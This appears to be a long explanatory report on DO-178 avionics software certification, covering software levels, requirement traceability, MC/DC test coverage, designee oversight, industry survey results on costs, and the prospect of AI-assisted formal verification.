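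The law requires a manufacturer to show that an aircraft, including its software, meets the airworthiness rules, but it does not require the use of DO-178. Without showing this, a manufacturer cannot get the type certificate that a new model needs to enter service. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance for software. A manufacturer that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, adds that any other method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval.

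Like the Ada mandate, DO-178 allows exceptions, but an aircraft manufacturer that departs from it has to show that its own method is as safe. Saving money is irrelevant, although a defense project could get an Ada waiver by showing that another language would cost less.

Older editions of DO-178 remain in use. The FAA lets a company that built approved software under DO-178B keep the same procedures for new software, as long as those procedures have no known deficiencies and the company does not claim to have met DO-178C. It also accepts unmodified software from the 1980s in new installations if its old grade was high enough and its service record is acceptable.

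### How a hazard sets the software level

The amount of evidence depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, went wrong or acted when it should not. According to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, a wrong or unintended action is often more serious than a loss of function. The worst effect to which the software could contribute determines its level:

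| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to cope, and a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 | 8 |
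| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | None | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DO-178C counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. "With independence" means that someone other than the person who did the work has to check it.

Because a false terrain warning counts as a major failure, the software containing the altitude callout must meet Level C. Designers can sometimes keep a program at a lower level by isolating it from other programs. If the callout shared a computer with Level A flight controls, a protected boundary could stop a fault in the callout from spreading to them.

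The figure of one in a billion rests on simple arithmetic, which Rushby reconstructs:

```
100 aircraft x 3,000 hours a year x 33 years  =  about 10 million flight hours
10 systems x 10 catastrophic failures each    =  100 possible failures
10 million hours x 100 possible failures      =  1 billion
```

For none of the hundred failures to happen in the whole fleet's lifetime, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Successful models now sell in the thousands and fly more hours a year, so these assumptions are out of date, but regulators have kept the figure.

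The number of objectives more than doubles from Level D to Level C, the largest step in the table. At Level D, a developer has to test the program against its high-level requirements, but does not have to test each low-level requirement or measure how much of the code the tests ran. The FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design at this level. From Level C upward, the developer also has to test the low-level requirements and measure code coverage.

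Moving from Level B to Level A adds one objective in DO-178B and two in DO-178C. Both versions add MC/DC, the strictest measure of test coverage, and DO-178C also adds a check on the compiler's output. The bigger difference is that Level A requires independent people to check much more of the work.

Rushby finds it puzzling that the hazard categories come with failure rates, while the objectives are all about whether the code is correct. Level A has more of these objectives, but nothing in DO-178 explains why a few more checks should make failure a hundred times rarer. He prefers other researchers' explanation, which treats the evidence as raising the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault. This explains the ordering of the levels, but it does not show that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and no practical amount of testing could show that.

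### Down the chain and back

DO-178 distinguishes two kinds of software requirement. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. For the callout, the complete chain might look like this:

| Link in the chain | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The warning system announces a descent through 500 feet |
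| High-level requirement R12 | Play "Five Hundred" when the height falls below 500 feet, but not when it rises through 500 |
| Low-level requirement L1 | When a new height reading arrives, keep the one before it |
| Low-level requirement L2 | If the previous reading was at least 500 and the new one is below 500, play the recording |
| Source code | The `if` statement in Check_Height |
| Object code | Instructions that compare each reading with 500 and skip the recording unless both comparisons succeed |
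| Tests | T41: 510 feet, then 490 (voice plays). T42: 490 feet, then 510 (silence) |

A reviewer follows the chain down to check that each step does everything the step above calls for, and up to check that it does nothing else. DO-178C requires developers to keep the links as separate records that can be followed in both directions.

Tests have their own trace links, and Pothon gives the purpose of each. Links from requirements to test cases show that every requirement has a test. Links from test cases to written test procedures show that someone implemented every case, and links from procedures to results show that someone ran every procedure.

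A complete chain can still contain weak tests. Suppose the programmer types 505 instead of 500. The voice still plays when the height drops from 510 to 490, and stays silent on the way up, so the program passes both T41 and T42. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, recommend testing just above, just below and exactly at the limit. Two more tests would do this for the callout:

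- **T43:** 500 feet, then 499 (voice plays)
- **T44:** 501 feet, then 500 (silence)

The program containing 505 fails T43 because it does not treat 500 as above its limit. T44 catches the error if a programmer writes "500 or below" where the requirement specifies "below 500".

The developer must also test abnormal inputs, such as a height of minus 40 from a broken sensor. DO-178C makes clear that these tests must also come from requirements. Someone must therefore decide in writing what the program should do with that reading, instead of leaving the tester to accept whatever happens.

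The chain begins with the system requirement. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178 relies on a separate process to get that requirement right. If 500 feet is the wrong height for the callout, a developer can meet every objective and still deliver software that calls out the wrong height.

### Requirements that arise along the way

Some details of a program have no counterpart in the requirements above them. L2 compares each reading with the previous one, but there is no previous reading when the computer starts up. R12 does not specify a starting value, so someone has to choose a sensible one. If the programmer chooses a large number, such as 60,000, the program will treat the first reading on the ground as a fall through 500 feet and announce it to the crew.

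DO-178 calls such a decision a derived requirement. The developer records and tests it like any other requirement. Under DO-178C, the developer also has to record the reason for it and send both the requirement and the reason to the people who assess the system's safety. Pothon notes that the newer definition depends on a requirement's content rather than its links. A low-level requirement can trace to R12 and still count as derived if it adds behavior that is not in R12.

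For example, one rule silences the voice until the aircraft has climbed past 600 feet. A developer following DO-178C would record this as a derived requirement and give rough air as the reason, even though it could pass as a detail of R12 because it concerns when the callout plays. The safety engineers might then ask what happens on a second approach after an abandoned landing. It is their job to consider such cases, whereas the programmer who wrote the line had no reason to think of this one.

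This works only if the programmer declares that the rule is new. Hayhurst and colleagues observe that nobody tests a derived requirement that isn't written down, and a check for untested requirements will miss it because it isn't on the list. DO-178 therefore needs some way to find code that implements undeclared requirements.

### Why the tests come from requirements and the measurement from code

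Tests based on the code alone cannot reveal that the programmer forgot a requirement, since a missing feature leaves no code to test. A tester working from the code is also tempted to take whatever the program does as the right answer. DO-178A required tests based on the structure of the code but did not define them. DO-178B dropped those tests and required developers to write all their tests from the requirements.

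Those tests have the opposite weakness, because they show that the program does what the requirements call for but can miss anything else it does. In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) draw the requirements and the program as two overlapping areas. Checking that every requirement has a test finds functions missing from the program. To find functions missing from the requirements, engineers must measure structural coverage, which shows how much of the code ran during the tests.

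At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision, such as the condition in an `if`, come out both true and false. Here is the callout with the undeclared rule added. `Armed` is true when the program starts:

```
if Previous_Height >= 500 and Current_Height < 500 and Armed then
   Play (Five_Hundred);
   Armed := False;
end if;
if Current_Height > 600 then
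   Armed := True;
end if;
```

None of the tests T41 to T44 goes above 600 feet, so the line `Armed := True` never runs. The coverage report shows the gap, and an engineer has to explain it. There are several possibilities:

- **Missing test.** A requirement covers the line, but nobody wrote a test that reaches it. The developer adds one.
- **Missing requirement.** The behavior is needed, but nobody wrote it down. The developer adds the requirement, has it assessed for safety and then tests it.
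- **Code left by mistake.** Nobody needs the line, so the developer removes it. DO-178B spoke of dead code, which cannot run at all. DO-178C widened the rule to "extraneous" code, which may well run but serves no requirement.
- **Deactivated code.** The line is there on purpose, for example for mechanics on the ground. It needs a requirement of its own and a safeguard that keeps it from running in flight.

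Any new test has to come from a requirement, because a test written just to make the line run would close the gap in the report but defeat the report's purpose.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) found nearly all of these in the software that steered HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. They tested the program, about 6,000 lines of C, against its specification and then measured which code had not run. They had forgotten to test what happened if the satellite entered one mode with its solar panels already open. The program checked for implausible voltages, but the specification did not mention the check. They also removed a function that limited the satellite's magnetic coils, which was never called because another function already did the job.

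They also found a plain error. An earlier version of the program had recorded the panels as 0 for closed and 1 for open. A later version tracked four panels separately, so "all open" became 15, but parts of the program still checked for 1. With its panels open, the satellite would have steered using the figures for closed panels. The difference was too small to notice in the simulations, but the measurement exposed the error by showing that one branch of the code never ran.

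Coverage would not always expose the 600-foot rule, however. If a tester simulates a whole approach from 1,000 feet, every statement in the callout runs and both decisions come out true and false. The software then satisfies the coverage rules for Levels B and C with the dangerous rule still in place. A reviewer might catch it by tracing the code back to the requirements, but the tests would be certain to catch it only under the coverage rule for Level A.

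### MC/DC, worked through

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false statement, such as `Current_Height < 500`, and a decision is the whole expression built from conditions. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition alone changes the decision's outcome.

For the callout, MC/DC requires a test in which the height falls through 500 feet while `Armed` is false. That happens only on a second descent, after the voice has spoken. A tester working from R12 would expect to hear the voice again, but the program would stay silent, so the test would fail and reveal the rule. Terrain warning software needs only Level C, so its developer would not have to meet MC/DC.

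A decision with both an `and` and an `or` shows the method better. Suppose a Level A program controls the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forward. If they opened in flight, the result could be catastrophic. The program lets them open if the left wheels are on the ground (A) and the right wheels are on the ground (B), or if a mechanic has turned on a test switch (C). The decision is (A and B) or C.

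Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false. Four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Left wheels down (A) | Right wheels down (B) | Switch on (C) | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

Each condition has its pair:

- **A:** TTF and FTF differ only in the left wheels, and the outcome changes from yes to no.
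- **B:** TTF and TFF differ only in the right wheels, and the outcome changes from yes to no.
- **C:** TFF and TFT differ only in the switch, and the outcome changes from no to yes.

The choice of tests depends on when each condition can affect the outcome. The left wheels can affect it only when the right wheels are down and the switch is off, because otherwise another condition already determines the outcome. Likewise, the right wheels matter only when the left wheels are down and the switch is off. The switch matters only when at least one set of wheels is off the ground.

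Three tests might seem sufficient. With TTF, TFT and FTF, every condition is true in one test and false in another, and the decision comes out both ways. But suppose the programmer left out the right wheels altogether and wrote "A or C":

| Test | Correct program, (A and B) or C | Faulty program, A or C |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes |
| TFT | Yes | Yes |
| FTF | No | No |
| TFF | No | **Yes** |

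The faulty program passes all three tests. It goes wrong only in the case TFF, when it would open the reversers with the left wheels on the runway and the right wheels still in the air.

Chilenski and Kurtz measured how much this matters by planting mistakes in decisions with three conditions, for instance by swapping an `and` for an `or`. Every set of tests that satisfied MC/DC detected all the mistakes. They also tried a weaker rule, which requires only that each condition come out both true and false in the object code. Under that rule, 27 percent of the test sets missed at least one mistake, although overall the sets detected 96 percent of the mistakes. The experiment favored MC/DC somewhat, because the planted mistakes were in the logic of decisions, which is what MC/DC examines.

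MC/DC is a compromise that avoids the stricter requirement of testing every combination of conditions in a decision. A decision with n separate conditions usually needs n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for all combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues report that more than four-fifths of the logical expressions in five Level A aircraft computers from 1995 had a single condition, but two expressions had at least 36. Testing all combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

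MC/DC is harder to apply when a condition appears twice. In `(A and B) or (A and C)`, a test can't change the first A without changing the second. DO-178C settled an old argument by officially allowing tests that change several conditions at once, provided the logic shows that only one of them could have affected the outcome. The number of tests needed also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. If the reverser program first computes `On_Ground := A and B` and then evaluates `On_Ground or C` on a separate line, the three weaker tests satisfy MC/DC for both lines, which is one test fewer than the same logic needs on a single line.

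The satellite study gives only modest support for MC/DC over simpler measures, since most of the benefit came from measuring coverage at all. Dupuy and Leveson found one problem that only MC/DC could have revealed, and it would have done no damage. Level B's rule would also have exposed the error with the solar panels, though they considered this luck, because it depended on a decision using `or` rather than `and`. Only 11 percent of the program's decisions had more than one condition, so MC/DC had few chances to find errors that simpler measures would miss.

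Rushby thinks that MC/DC also serves purposes that DO-178B never stated. If tests based on the requirements are to exercise every condition in the code, the requirements must be about as detailed as the code. A team with vague requirements cannot reach full coverage until it writes better ones.

### From source code to object code

The aircraft runs object code, and a compiler can add instructions to it that no programmer wrote. For example, when an Ada program stores a newly calculated height, the compiler may add a check that the value lies within its declared range. The source code then contains only a plain assignment, while the object code also contains a branch that the tests may never take. Range checks are meant to make programs safer, but they also make them a little harder to trace.

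Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that, in programs with a lot of logic, tests that execute every statement of source code may cover 75 percent or less of the object code.

At Level A, developers must look for object code that they cannot trace directly to the source, and show that it is correct. DO-178B mentioned this in its text but left it out of its tables, and many developers misunderstood it. DO-178C made it an objective and extended it from compilers to the other tools that produce the final program. Engineers can compile a representative sample of each kind of statement they use and study the compiler's output. They do not usually read the whole program in machine instructions.

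Chilenski and Kurtz wanted the same check at Levels B and C for object-oriented languages, whose compilers do more that the source code doesn't show. In Java, a programmer can write one block of cleanup code that runs however a procedure ends. The compiler may copy that block to every exit or insert a jump to it at each one. A test of the source code might never show that the compiler had missed an exit. DO-178C's tables still require the check only at Level A.

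### Who checks the work

Independence is the first safeguard. At the higher levels, someone other than the engineer who wrote a requirement or piece of code must verify it. A tool can take that person's place for some checks, but the developer must then show that the tool can be trusted. Quality assurance staff, who check whether the team is following its plans, must also have the authority to get problems corrected.

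The colleague who checks the code works for the same company, so somebody also has to represent the regulator. The FAA has too few engineers to follow every project and relies heavily on designees, who are engineers it approves to judge compliance on its behalf. Many of them work for the manufacturer whose software they examine.

Designees usually review a project in four stages. They examine the plans before development starts. They review the work again when roughly half of the requirements, design and code are ready, while mistakes are still easy to correct, and again about halfway through the testing. The last review covers the complete evidence. Traceability lets designees work from samples, because they can pick any requirement and follow it to its code and test results, or pick a line of code and ask why it is there. The FAA makes the final decision, but it may choose to stay out of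 the software review. In that case, the developer satisfies the objectives for dealing with the regulator simply by producing the documents.

The manufacturer pays the designee who inspects its work. A designee who rejects a test report may delay an aircraft on which colleagues, managers and the designee's own career depend. Rushby acknowledges that the arrangement can look like the "fox guarding the henhouse". The argument for it is that a designee knows the system better than a visitor could, is present throughout the project, and adds to the number of people doing oversight. Unlike European authorities, the FAA does not charge manufacturers for its services, so it would need a much larger budget to do the designees' work with its own staff.

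Both arguments are plausible, and Rushby supports neither with data. His account of why the system works depends partly on conditions outside DO-178. Only a few companies build aircraft systems, most have done it for a long time, and he expects them to care about the purpose of the rules as well as their wording. A designee in such a company has support from colleagues. In a company under pressure to cut corners, the same designee would need to be unusually stubborn. The regulator would also have the greatest need for that company's records, which would be the most likely to mislead.

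### What DO-178 leaves to the developer

Only the objectives in DO-178 are binding. The standard also describes activities for meeting them, but Pothon stresses that these are suggestions, and a developer may substitute others that produce the same evidence. For example, a small team could keep its trace records in a spreadsheet, while a large one would probably buy a database.

DO-178 does not fix the order of the work either. A team can write part of the code before it has finished the requirements, and DO-178B allowed developers to reconstruct missing records from existing code, which is useful for a company that wants to put an older program into an aircraft. But if an engineer derives the requirements from the callout's code, the 600-foot rule becomes a requirement. The links are then complete and the tests all pass, so only someone who asks what the callout ought to do will notice the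 danger.

A developer can also propose a different method for meeting an objective, such as mathematical proof in place of some tests, but it is hard to know what the new method has to achieve. An alternative to MC/DC, for example, might test the code just as thoroughly but fail to expose vague requirements. DO-178C's companion document now gives reasons for each objective, though Pothon says they were finished too late to help settle the committee's debates. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the whole argument that meeting the objectives makes software acceptable, but found it hard to tell why some of the evidence should support the conclusions drawn from it.

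The developer also chooses the programming language, so suppliers for the Boeing 777 could use Ada for some systems and C for others under the same rules. DO-178 does require the developer to adopt and follow a written coding standard. Some choices also make the required evidence harder to produce. A language whose compiler adds a lot of hidden code means more work at Level A, and long, intricate decisions need more tests. Developers therefore have a reason to write simple code in a restricted part of the language, although no regulator requires it.

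## What traceability costs, and what firms would do without the rule

Regulators have never withdrawn DO-178, so nobody can observe what manufacturers would do without it, as people could with Ada after its mandate ended in 1997. The next best evidence comes from asking manufacturers. In the late 1990s they complained to the FAA that getting software approved took too much time and money, and that some of the required work added little. The agency commissioned an independent team to find out whether they were right.

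*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Holloway and colleagues, 1998) reports that more than 120 people attended the team's first workshop and recorded over 200 issues. A questionnaire then tested the most urgent issues on a larger group, and Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) published the results in a second report with the same title. The second report's five authors were a NASA manager, two professors and two independent designees. The team deliberately had no members from the FAA or from manufacturers.

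### Who answered the 1999 survey

The team could not draw a random sample because there was no public list of people who develop software under DO-178B. It found companies through workshop attendance, RTCA's membership and FAA offices, and each company decided whom to register. More than 70 companies registered 416 people. Of these, 300 replied and 292 gave usable answers. The response rate of 72 percent is high, but the survey has no data on the people whom companies chose not to register. Companies could also register as many people as they liked, so a few large firms may have strongly influenced the results.

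All the companies were in the United States, and about three-quarters of the respondents worked for suppliers of airborne equipment. The survey included only people with DO-178B experience, so it has no comparison group outside the rule. It also collected opinions rather than financial records. About 45 percent of respondents had also worked under military standards, some of which required tracing too, so even the habits respondents would keep voluntarily may have started with a mandate.

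### What firms would keep and what they would drop

For several activities, the team asked what the work cost, how valuable it was, and how much of it the respondent's company would do if DO-178B did not require it:

| Activity | Cost substantial or nearly prohibitive | Somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do the same or almost as much | Would do substantially less or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
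| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79%, depending on the objective | 73% | no figure |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% | no figure |
| Checks by an independent person | 48% | 82% | 58.5% | 30% |
| Showing that software tools can be trusted | 40% | no figure | no figure | 63% |
| MC/DC | 74.5% | 47.5% | 24% | 71% |

Most respondents thought tracing was expensive but would have done it even without the rule. Nearly all of them used the links to check that they had covered every requirement, 91 percent to choose which tests to rerun after a change, and 81 percent to see what a change would affect. Checking coverage is much of what DO-178B requires, but the other two uses save developers work. These firms resemble the "high-end" users in Ramesh and Jarke's defense study, who traced because it helped them.

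Twenty-three percent said they traced only for certification. Hayhurst and colleagues found this less worrying than it sounds, because all but two of these respondents also used the links for at least one of the three purposes. That is only mildly reassuring, since someone who uses the links only to check coverage of the requirements may well be doing it for certification.

MC/DC, which requires testers to show that each condition can change a decision on its own, had far less support than tracing. Of those who answered, 67.5 percent called its cost substantial and 7 percent called it nearly prohibitive. Without the rule, 61 percent expected their companies to do substantially less MC/DC and 10 percent expected them to do none. Only respondents with Level A experience, about 60 percent of the total, got these questions, so this is not quite the same group that rated tracing.

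MC/DC also seldom revealed errors. Twelve percent of respondents had never found one with it, and 59 percent had done so only rarely. But of the 116 people who had found at least some, 21 reported safety-critical errors. Several of the 21 may have reported the same one, and a couple of respondents thought simpler coverage measures would have caught the same errors as MC/DC. Another wrote that the errors were rare but the hardest to find. At Level A, where a failure can destroy an aircraft, finding a few such errors could justify a lot of tedious testing.

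Tracing source code to object code had a similar record. In the survey, 57 percent of the Level A group did this tracing, 75 percent of those had to do extra verification as a result, 41 percent of those found more errors, and half of those found safety-related ones. This means about 9 percent of the whole group found safety-related errors this way.

A mandate has the most effect where firms would otherwise stop doing the work. Judging by these answers, firms did MC/DC largely because of the rule, while at most about a third of respondents expected their firms to cut back on tracing without it. The likely reason is that a firm recovers some of the cost of tracing whenever it changes its software, whereas MC/DC adds expense to every project and usually finds little. When MC/DC does prevent an accident, much of the benefit goes to passengers who never dealt with the firm. The market-failure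 argument therefore fits MC/DC better than it fits traceability.

But expense explains only part of this. Most respondents who had checked their tools thought it was cheap, and 57 percent of them had found errors in a testing tool by checking. Yet 63 percent would have done less checking, or none, without the rule.

While 87 percent of respondents valued tracing, only 66 percent expected their firms to do as much of it without the rule, so at least a fifth held the first view but not the second. The gap is about the same for independent checks and for MC/DC. These respondents may have seen a benefit that their employers would not pay for, or they may have thought the rule required more of these activities than was sensible. The survey questions do not distinguish between these explanations.

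I would expect the answers to overstate how much tracing would survive.

Respondents were describing firms that had already trained staff and bought tools, and whose competitors also had to trace. If the rule disappeared, a competitor that stopped tracing could offer a lower price, and firms that had meant to continue might stop too.

### Links that only look complete

In the same survey, only 9 percent of respondents said they identified derived requirements and submitted them to a safety assessment, as DO-178B required. The most common practice, at 40 percent, was to link them to an existing higher-level requirement that was somewhat related. Another 21 percent created a placeholder requirement to link to, and 14.5 percent did not identify derived requirements at all.

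A programmer following the most common practice would link R12 to the line of code that silences the altitude callout until 600 feet. The trace table would then be complete, and the safety engineers would have no reason to look at the line. Yet 22.6 percent of all respondents said that a derived requirement had led to a safety-related change in a system's design. Many of the firms that would have kept tracing without the rule were apparently already failing to identify derived requirements, one of the most useful parts of tracing.

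MC/DC had similar problems. About a third of the Level A group measured coverage separately from the requirements-based tests, which defeats the purpose of using coverage to check those tests. Thirteen people had not done MC/DC on either source or object code, although Level A requires it.

Good trace links cannot fix a bad requirement either. Twenty-eight percent of all respondents had worked on a system that met DO-178B but had a software-related error serious enough for a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive. They named 146 causes, 69 of which were problems in the requirements.

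### Conflicting rulings and unpredictable audits

The FAA's regional offices often disagreed about whether a developer's evidence was good enough. The survey asked 77 people about this, all of whom knew their main office well enough to rate it. Of these, 52 had worked with more than one office, and 39 had received inconsistent guidance within the previous three years. Twenty-four of the 39, about 61 percent, said it had caused major additional costs. That is a small group, but few of them described the conflicts as rare.

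Officials within one office could disagree too. Half of the 77 reported that an office had gone back on a verbal agreement, and a fifth reported that it had gone back on a written one, most often because the staff had changed. Respondents who used several offices mostly did so because their customers were in different regions, although workshop participants had suspected manufacturers of seeking out lenient offices.

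More than half of all respondents had needed to update documents at or near the end of a project, even though the changes affected neither safety nor maintenance. In most of these cases, the updates delayed approval.

Part of the trouble is that DO-178B lets developers propose their own methods, and someone who understands software has to judge each one. Respondents complained that the offices had too few such people.

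More than a decade later, Dodd and Habli (2012), in *Safety certification of airborne software*, still described audits as time-consuming and their outcome as "unpredictable". They proposed forecasting the outcome statistically from data that a developer collects throughout a project. After trying this on 58 software releases from nine aerospace projects, they concluded that the method could help predict audit outcomes. Without a good forecast, a developer may not know when to stop preparing and may do extra work as insurance. The study also ran into confidentiality problems, which may help explain why so little data of this kind is public.

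### How much DO-178 adds to the price of software

The available estimates come from AFuzion, a company that sells DO-178 training and consulting. In its paper *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman writes that DO-178B raised costs by 20 to 40 percent and that DO-178C raises initial software engineering costs by 25 to 40 percent. His baseline is medium-quality software of the kind that banks and consumers use.

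Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) reports that new suppliers expected the standard to add 50 to 100 percent to development costs, while experienced ones put the figure at 20 percent. The magazine was quoting Hilderman, then a vice president at Enea, which supplied products for DO-178B projects, so this is not an independent second opinion. In both jobs he had a reason to tell customers that the cost was manageable with the right help.

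His figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. He puts Level D software at 15 percent above the baseline, and says Level C takes 35 percent more effort than Level D:

```
1.15 x 1.35 = 1.55
```

That makes Level C 55 percent more expensive than ordinary software, well outside his own range, unless he meant the 35 percent to be relative to the baseline too. He describes the step from Level B to Level A as quite minor, although three-quarters of the Level A group in the 1999 survey called the cost of MC/DC substantial or worse. He also claims that products developed under DO-178 have 80 to 90 percent fewer returns, but offers no data.

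According to Electronic Design, LynuxWorks sold the same version of its operating system with and without DO-178B certification records, and customers who bought it without the records paid significantly less. The magazine gives no figures, and the difference may include more than the cost of producing the records, because a seller can charge more to customers who have few alternatives.

Certified operating systems also tended to be older versions, because even a minor change meant certifying the software again. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) discusses this as the "Big Freeze problem". The resulting loss is improvements that nobody makes, so it does not appear in any development budget.

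*Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) says that checking critical software may take 50 to 70 percent of development resources. This is much higher than Hilderman's estimates but compatible with them, because it includes testing that developers would do on ordinary software too. Suppose a program would normally cost $10 million, including $3.5 million for checking. If DO-178 adds 40 percent and all of it goes into checking, the program costs $14 million and checking takes $7.5 million, or 54 percent.

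### The FAA's search for something cheaper

Heimdahl and Leveson's 2011–2014 study was the FAA's attempt to find a less expensive method that was equally safe. Leveson had also worked on the 1999 survey. The researchers compared DO-178B with standards from IEEE, NASA and the medical device industry and found nothing to replace it. They concluded that avionics software is "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive".

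They also polled people in the industry, sending 490 requests and getting 64 usable replies, or 13 percent. Of these respondents, 83 percent thought their company's standards were effective, 57 percent thought the assurance process reduced errors, and almost half thought it increased costs.

Seeing no replacement, the team looked for savings within the existing process. It expected the largest savings from getting requirements right early, when mistakes are cheap to correct. One method it favored was Leveson's STPA, in which analysts ask what would happen if each command in a system were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. For the altitude callout, they would consider what happens if it fails to sound on a second approach. In the team's trial on a flight guidance system, STPA found three times as many safety issues in the requirements as an older method did. The result is promising,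 but the team had a stake in it and wanted a further trial with an aviation company.

The team was more skeptical about a toolmaker's promise of large savings. Esterel Technologies sold software that turns a detailed model of a program into code, and calculated the benefit like this:

| Work the tools would save | Share of development cost |
|---|---|
| Writing code by hand | 20% |
| Testing individual units of code | 30% |
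| Part of the system and integration testing | 10% |
| **Total** | **60%** |

Heimdahl and colleagues thought coding was closer to 5 percent of the work. They also rejected the second claim, because a trustworthy code generator only guarantees that the code matches the model. Someone still has to test the model against the requirements, so most of the testing moves to an earlier stage.

The team was also unsure that the benefits of MC/DC justified its cost, though it advised keeping the measure until someone found a better one. It was particularly wary of tools that generate tests to satisfy coverage measures. In experiments by Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota, such tests did worse on most systems than the same number of random tests. MC/DC seems to work much better as a check on tests that people have written from the requirements than as a target for test-generation tools.

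Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof as SPARK's tools do for Ada programs, looked better. Airbus and Dassault Aviation had replaced some unit tests with proofs and saved money on maintenance, because they could rerun a proof after a change instead of rewriting tests. But the team warned that a proof can be misleading if it is based on a wrong assumption, and some proofs still needed a specialist with a doctorate.

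### Experiments on tracing itself

Few people have tested whether tracing helps. *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarizes a controlled experiment that Mäder ran with Alexander Egyed. They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects and supplied trace links for half of the tasks. With links, participants worked 24 percent faster on average and correctly solved 50 percent more tasks.

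The participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the experiment mostly measured whether they could work out what to change and where. They also didn't have to create the links themselves. Suppose a typical change takes ten hours and links save 2.4 of them. A team that spends 480 hours creating and updating its links would need 200 changes to recover that time, or fewer if it also counts the mistakes it avoids. Aircraft software that stays in service for decades could go through that many changes, but a short-lived product might not.

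Mäder and Patrick Rempel then studied medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a development activity and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder reports that traceability significantly affected the defect rate. "Affected" may be too strong for this study design, since careful developers could both keep better links and write better code. His summary gives no figure for the size of the effect. The result is still useful because no regulator required these projects to trace.

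A rule can also produce links too poor to deliver these benefits. Rempel describes an analysis of the trace records that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. Every company had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious faults, such as missing or redundant links. He observes that projects rarely plan their tracing and often add it as an afterthought.

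Traceability may be impossible to add afterwards. *When Traceability Goes Awry* describes an investigation at one company that failed because the links it needed were generally missing. Rebuilding them from existing records took a lot of time and was impossible in most cases.

### What AI does to the cost

Researchers were training software to fill in missing links well before the current generation of AI. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) describes a system trained and tested on six open-source projects. Developers on such projects often record a code change without noting which bug report or request it answers. In safety-critical work, someone still has to check the links such a system produces, because a wrong link looks just like a right one in a trace table. Checking a link means reading the requirement and the code, which accounts for much of the cost of creating the link in the first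 place.

Proofs do not have this problem, because a small program called a proof checker can reject any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI, since the checker will reject any nonsense a model writes and the model can try again. He expected formal verification to become far cheaper and more necessary, because people would rather have a proof than review large amounts of AI-written code themselves.

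Within a year the cost had fallen a long way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover the libraries' compiled code, which is what a processor runs. Proofs about a single operating system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in the result, but a proof checker can verify the proofs without relying on the company's claims.

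These were security properties, such as the absence of certain memory errors, which people want from almost any program. Proving that the altitude callout works would take an extra step, because someone would first have to write R12 in a precise form:

```
For every two height readings in a row:
if the first is at least 500 and the second is below 500,
the voice plays.
```

The program with the 600-foot rule does not satisfy this requirement. If the readings are 510, 450, 580 and 490, the voice plays after the second reading but not after the fourth. A proof has to cover every sequence of readings, so an attempted proof would fail and expose the rule. It would succeed if an AI system had worked out the requirement from the code, because the requirement would then include the 600-foot rule. As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more important that the requirement comes from somewhere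 other than the code.

Lower costs could also change which activities need a mandate. Several respondents in 1999 said that MC/DC had become cheaper once they had tools for it, and firms might voluntarily keep a check that costs almost nothing. But firms were reluctant to check their own tools even though most of them already considered those checks cheap, which is a reason to doubt that all of them would keep MC/DC.

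Heimdahl and colleagues pointed out that skilled engineers notice other problems while doing routine checks, and that nobody knew how much safety would suffer if tools took over this work. An engineer who links the 600-foot line to a requirement by hand must at least look at both, and might wonder what happens on the second approach.

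## What aircraft accidents and incidents say about DO-178

Manufacturers bear the cost of DO-178 for the sake of safety, and by 2011 the safety record looked very good. Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, at least among airlines that met North American and Western European standards. Software had also prevented crashes, because enhanced terrain warning systems, which depend on it, had largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, once the cause of half of all aviation deaths.

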